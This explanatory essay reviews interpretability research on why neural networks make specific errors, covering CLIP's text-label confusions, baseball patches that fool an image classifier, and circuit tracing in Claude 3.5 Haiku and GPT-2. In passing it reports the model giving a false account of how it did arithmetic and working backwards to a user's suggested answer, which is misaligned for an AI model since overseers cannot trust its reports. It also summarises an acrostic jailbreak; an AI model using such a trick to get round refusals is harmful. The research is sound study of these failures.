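The network makes the mistake whenever the gap is positive. In an invented example, a classifier is given an image of an apple beside a card with "iPod" written on it and labels the image "iPod". Three of its components are active.

| Component suppressed | Score for "iPod" | Score for "apple" | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
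| None | 14 | 12 | 2 | |
| A (responds to the written word) | 11 | 12 | −1 | −3 |
| B (responds to any object in the centre) | 11 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| C (responds to round fruit) | 14 | 10 | 4 | +2 |

Suppressing A changes the answer from "iPod" to the correct label, "apple". The probability of "iPod" drops from 88% to 27% when softmax is applied to these two labels alone. Suppressing B lowers the score for "iPod" by just as much, but it also lowers the score for "apple", so B did not cause the mistake. Even without any suppression, C contributes more to the score for "apple" than to the score for "iPod".

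Suppressing a component and checking whether the mistake disappears is not a conclusive test of whether that component caused it. Other components may compensate for the suppressed one and hide its role. Suppression can also put the network in a state it never normally reaches, so the answer may change for reasons that have little to do with the original mistake. The evidence is stronger if researchers can also produce the same mistake by inserting the component's activity when the network processes an input it had handled correctly.

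### Words and pictures in CLIP

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI put handwritten labels on everyday objects and showed photographs of them to CLIP. When they put a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP identified the apple as an iPod, according to the technology site The Decoder. The researchers had reason to expect this seemingly absurd mistake because of what they had seen inside the network.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues examined units in a late layer of CLIP's vision half by looking at the images and words that activated each unit most. Of the 50 units they checked, 76% seemed to have one understandable meaning. Many responded to an idea in any form. One responded to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Another, described in OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, responded to piggy banks and to the characters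 "$$$".

If a unit responds to both a word and an object, writing the word on a picture should make CLIP more likely to name the object. Goh and colleagues tested this by adding text at eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Text added | Label it should produce | Photographs that received this label | How they found the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | From a unit |
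| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | By trying short label names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | From a unit |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% | From a unit |

The researchers found "shark" and "iPod" by trying label names until one worked. This requires no knowledge of the network, so both words are weak evidence for the explanation. "Meow" and "$$$" are better evidence because neither is the name of a label. Even so, the researchers changed the picture and not the unit, so other parts of CLIP that respond to text may have contributed. Better wording of the candidate labels considerably reduced these errors, which suggests that CLIP had detected both the apple and the note.

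### A baseball that turned a whale into a shark

Two years earlier, in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) had predicted some even stranger errors. An activation atlas maps what one layer of a network responds to. To make one, they recorded about a million activations from the convolutional network InceptionV1 as it processed photographs, and arranged them so that similar ones lay close together. They then generated a picture for each part of the map, showing what the network was responding to there.

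They used these maps to compare pairs of labels. One of the patterns that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. This suggested that a baseball might count as evidence for a shark. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the answer became "baseball".

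Someone who saw only the photograph and the label would probably have called this error uninterpretable, but the map made it predictable. Another map suggested that the network partly used its steam locomotive detectors to recognise a scuba diver's air tank, and this also led to a patch that changed the label.

The predictions were often wrong. Carter and colleagues tried ten patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and produced the intended label about two times in five. Choosing the best corner and size for each photograph raised the success rate to about half. They tested only one network, and they found no working patch for many pairs of labels. It also helped that stitching and teeth look alike. A person would have more trouble seeing the connection if a unit responded to things with nothing in common, as superposition allows.

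### Two paths to 95

Single units in language models often respond to many unrelated things, so tracing a circuit from unit to unit is difficult. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and its companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, avoid this problem by using a replacement model. For the first paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained new components to imitate part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. The replacement has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can label many of these features by looking at the texts that activate them.

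For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which maps how the active features raise or lower one another's activity as the model produces its answer. Because the graph describes the replacement model rather than Claude, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by changing the corresponding features in Claude.

To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other found the exact last digit by combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5", as in a memorised addition table. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

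When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph showed no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain calculations by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to calculate in a different way. A model's explanation of its mistake may therefore be just as unreliable.

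The two methods can also produce the same mistake. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. The model could also get 85 if its rough estimate was near 86 and the last digit was right. An observer who saw only the answer could not tell which had happened. A sum with no carrying, such as 31 + 58, would be a better test, because a poor estimate could turn 89 into 79 or 99 but a forgotten carry could not. Lindsey and colleagues did not run this comparison.

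The researchers did produce one specific wrong answer by changing the last-digit path. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's numbering counts from 1959, so the volume appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. Only the last digit changed, and it matched the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. This is strong evidence that the model computes the last digit separately and uses the same computation well outside ordinary sums.

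### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found an even less orderly method in four freely downloadable models. They mostly studied Llama 3 8B, with problems such as 226 − 68. To find the components that mattered, they replaced one component's output with its output for another problem, such as 21 + 17. If r is the original answer (158), r′ is the other answer (38) and P* is a probability after the replacement, the component's effect is

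E = ½ [(P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r)].

If the probability of 38 rises from 1% to 3% and that of 158 falls from 80% to 40%, the effect is ½ (2 + 1) = 1.5. The rise of two percentage points counts twice as much as the fall of 40 because the formula uses relative changes.

About 200 units in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's units, were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Each of these units seemed to follow a simple rule. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. The activity of others depended on whether the first number was even or what range it fell in. The model answers 158 because many of these rules each raise that number's score slightly, though no single rule gives the answer. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important units to a recognisable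 type of rule.

When the researchers switched off all units of one type, accuracy fell from about 95% to 66% on average on problems where the rule applied, and fell less on other problems. Switching off units whose rules fit a particular problem did much more damage than switching off the same number of units with unrelated rules. These tests show that the partial rules help to produce right answers.

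The theory also suggests that wrong answers should tend to share properties with the right one, such as its approximate size or its last digit. In an invented example, one rule supports results from 150 to 180, another supports those from 140 to 160, and a third supports those ending in 8. The right answer, 158, fits all three rules, while 148 and 168 each fit two and 731 fits none. If the second rule fails to activate, 168 has as much support as 158.

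Nikankin and colleagues did not test this prediction, but they did compare 50 problems that the model solved with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant units on average, so a lack of rules did not cause the errors. The units' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on those problems, which may explain why the model missed the right answer but not why it gave a particular wrong one. The models in the study also store several digits in one token, and a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might work quite differently.

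### Invented facts about familiar names

Language models sometimes make up facts instead of saying that they don't know. Lindsey and colleagues traced part of this behaviour by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and asking the same about "Michael Batkin", a name the model did not recognise. It replied that it could not find a record of Batkin.

The graph suggested that features for "can't answer" are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, so the model doesn't need to detect that it lacks an answer before declining. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features, for "known entity" or "known answer", which suppress the default. Michael Batkin's name doesn't activate them, so the "can't answer" features stay active.

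The researchers tested this account by boosting the "known answer" features while the model answered the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, once chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers that suggested uncertainty.

The same circuit helps explain a mistake the model made without any interference. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer about Karpathy too. Apparently, recognising his name had activated these features,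 which led the model to answer.

This explains why the model answered at all, but only loosely why it chose that paper, a famous one from Karpathy's field. The interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, and some did not work: boosting the "unknown name" features, for example, was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

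### Circuits that miss the errors

Researchers often choose a circuit because it explains a model's correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues, for instance, searched for theirs using only problems the model had solved. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* whether such circuits also reproduce the model's wrong answers.

Their main example was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, which had to complete sentences like "Katie and Vanessa went to the park, and Vanessa gave a bone to". The right answer is "Katie". The model chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. A 2023 paper by Kevin Wang and colleagues had described a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. An attention head is one of several parts of an attention step that work in parallel. Some of the 26 copy a name into the answer, and others make them less likely to copy the name that appears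 twice. Backup heads copy names when the usual ones are missing, so suppressing a single head can give a misleading result.

Zhang and colleagues left each circuit intact and replaced the activity outside it with averages from other sentences. They then measured how often the circuit gave the same name as the whole model.

| Circuit | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
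|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Found by ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Found by Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The last three methods search automatically for the connections that matter. A program that always gave the right name would score 100% and 0%, and three of the four circuits score uncomfortably close to that.

A standard measure of a circuit's quality hides the problem. If m is the average amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the strongest wrong one, the measure is

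F = (m of the circuit − m with everything replaced) / (m of the model − m with everything replaced).

Suppose a model favours the right answer by 3 points in 99 sentences and the wrong one by 1 point in the hundredth, for an average of 2.96. A circuit that favours the right answer by 2.9 points in all 100 sentences has an F of 0.98 if m is 0 when everything is replaced, but it misses the model's only error. The hand-made circuit for GPT-2 scored 0.956, and the arithmetic circuits that Nikankin and colleagues found scored 0.96 on a similar measure. Neither score means that its circuit explains 96% of what the model does.

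Errors are often close calls, and any imperfect copy of a model will fail to match the model's answer on some of those. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers that were equally close. For one circuit in Llama 3.1 that answers science questions, agreement with the full model on right answers then dropped from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors. Close calls therefore seem to explain the whole gap in agreement between right answers and errors for some circuits, though not for any of the GPT-2 circuits in the table.

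The results also depend on the replacement values. When activity outside the hand-made circuit was replaced with activity from a different sentence instead of an average, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on right answers fell to 91.2%.

### Why GPT-2 named the wrong person

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-made circuit lacked. They added 63 combinations of head and sentence position and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new sentences. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Comparable random additions reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. A simple bias towards the repeated name, set to lose the same number of right answers, reproduced 20.4%.

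The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. Many of these errors, oddly, depended on the object in the sentence, such as the bone. Some of the added heads carry information about the object, and this information changed the output of the heads that normally discourage copying the repeated name, so the model copied it. Inserting only the changed output into the original circuit made it choose the wrong name in 120 of the 137 cases.

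In another test, the researchers kept the sentence the same but replaced the information the added heads took from the object's position with what they would have taken from the word "snack". The circuit then gave the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When the researchers repeated this with the discouraging heads' output held fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. Much of the object's influence evidently passes through the discouraging heads, though the experiment does not show which property of the object matters.

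A second cause was in the first layer, where five heads altered how the model represented the correct name, making later heads less likely to copy it. This change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

People would be unlikely to confuse the giver with the recipient just because the gift was a bone instead of a snack. The error is therefore non-human, but its cause is partly known. This is probably the most detailed explanation here of why a language model gave particular wrong answers, and it covers a tiny, old model choosing between two names.

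### How much the circuits leave out

Even the larger circuit missed a quarter of GPT-2's errors. The analysis also covered only attention heads. The rest of the model, including the layers that process each token separately, ran in full and was left unexplained.

The gaps are larger in the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are all successes. Where the replacement model fails to match the original, the graph contains "error nodes", which make up the difference but have no interpretation. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them.

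The graphs show only which features were active, which is a particular limitation for studying mistakes because many mistakes happen when something fails to become active. In one test, a user hid a dangerous word in the initials of four other words and asked for instructions. Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out the word, started to comply and refused only in its next sentence. The graph showed that the model had produced the letters more or less independently and had no internal representation of the whole word until it had written it. But the graph could not show why the model started to comply after writing the word.

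The researchers guessed that the model had not yet connected the word with the request for instructions. They could make the model refuse immediately by boosting a feature that represents the two together, but boosting features for the word alone never made refusal the most likely response. The guess was probably right, but it came from comparing several graphs, not from the graph of the mistake itself.

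A single circuit can also be misleading if a model does the same task in several ways. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai and Geva (2026) mixed tasks that models handle through different mechanisms. Standard methods merged the mechanisms into one circuit, which scored about as well as the separate circuits. An error that depends on only one mechanism would be hard to find in the merged circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by tracing each prompt separately. It found that, for sentences like the one about Katie and Vanessa, circuits for different languages share components but pass different signals between them.

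Most of these methods explain a single token. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026) points out that researchers usually select circuits for one behaviour, and that these circuits do not describe how the parts of a model work together over a whole answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it goes wrong, so a circuit for the last token could easily miss the step that caused the mistake.

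### Human-like errors with human-like causes

None of these studies shows that a human-like error in a network has the same cause as the corresponding error in people. Most of the mistakes they trace don't resemble human errors, though a few do. Goh and colleagues compare CLIP's trouble with written labels to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and make more mistakes when naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "green" printed in red. CLIP had a very high error rate on the same kind of picture.

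Recordings published in 2005 showed that some human brain cells, much like the units in CLIP, respond to photographs and drawings of a particular person and also to the person's written name. CLIP and people thus share similar behaviour and a similar kind of unit, but Goh and colleagues did not test whether such cells cause the Stroop effect in people. Unlike people, CLIP also cannot take longer over a difficult picture.

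Checking arithmetic may be another case. According to Zhang and colleagues, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that models often accept a wrong solution because they check whether its numbers agree with each other, not whether the calculation is correct. Someone marking homework in a hurry might do the same. Lindsey and colleagues also describe Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from an answer the user had suggested and making up an intermediate value that would lead to it. They call this motivated reasoning, a term also used for a common human failing. In both cases researchers traced the cause of the error in the model, but the comparison with people is only an analogy.

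Binding errors may be the best candidate for an error with the same cause in vision-language models and people, because keeping track of individual objects seems to prevent them in both. But the evidence for models comes from their internal components, while the evidence for people comes mostly from changing what they see and for how long. A more direct test would be to use the model's components to predict which new scenes should cause the most mix-ups, then show those scenes briefly to people. If people made the same mix-ups, and made fewer when a cue drew their attention to the right location, a shared cause would be much more plausible.
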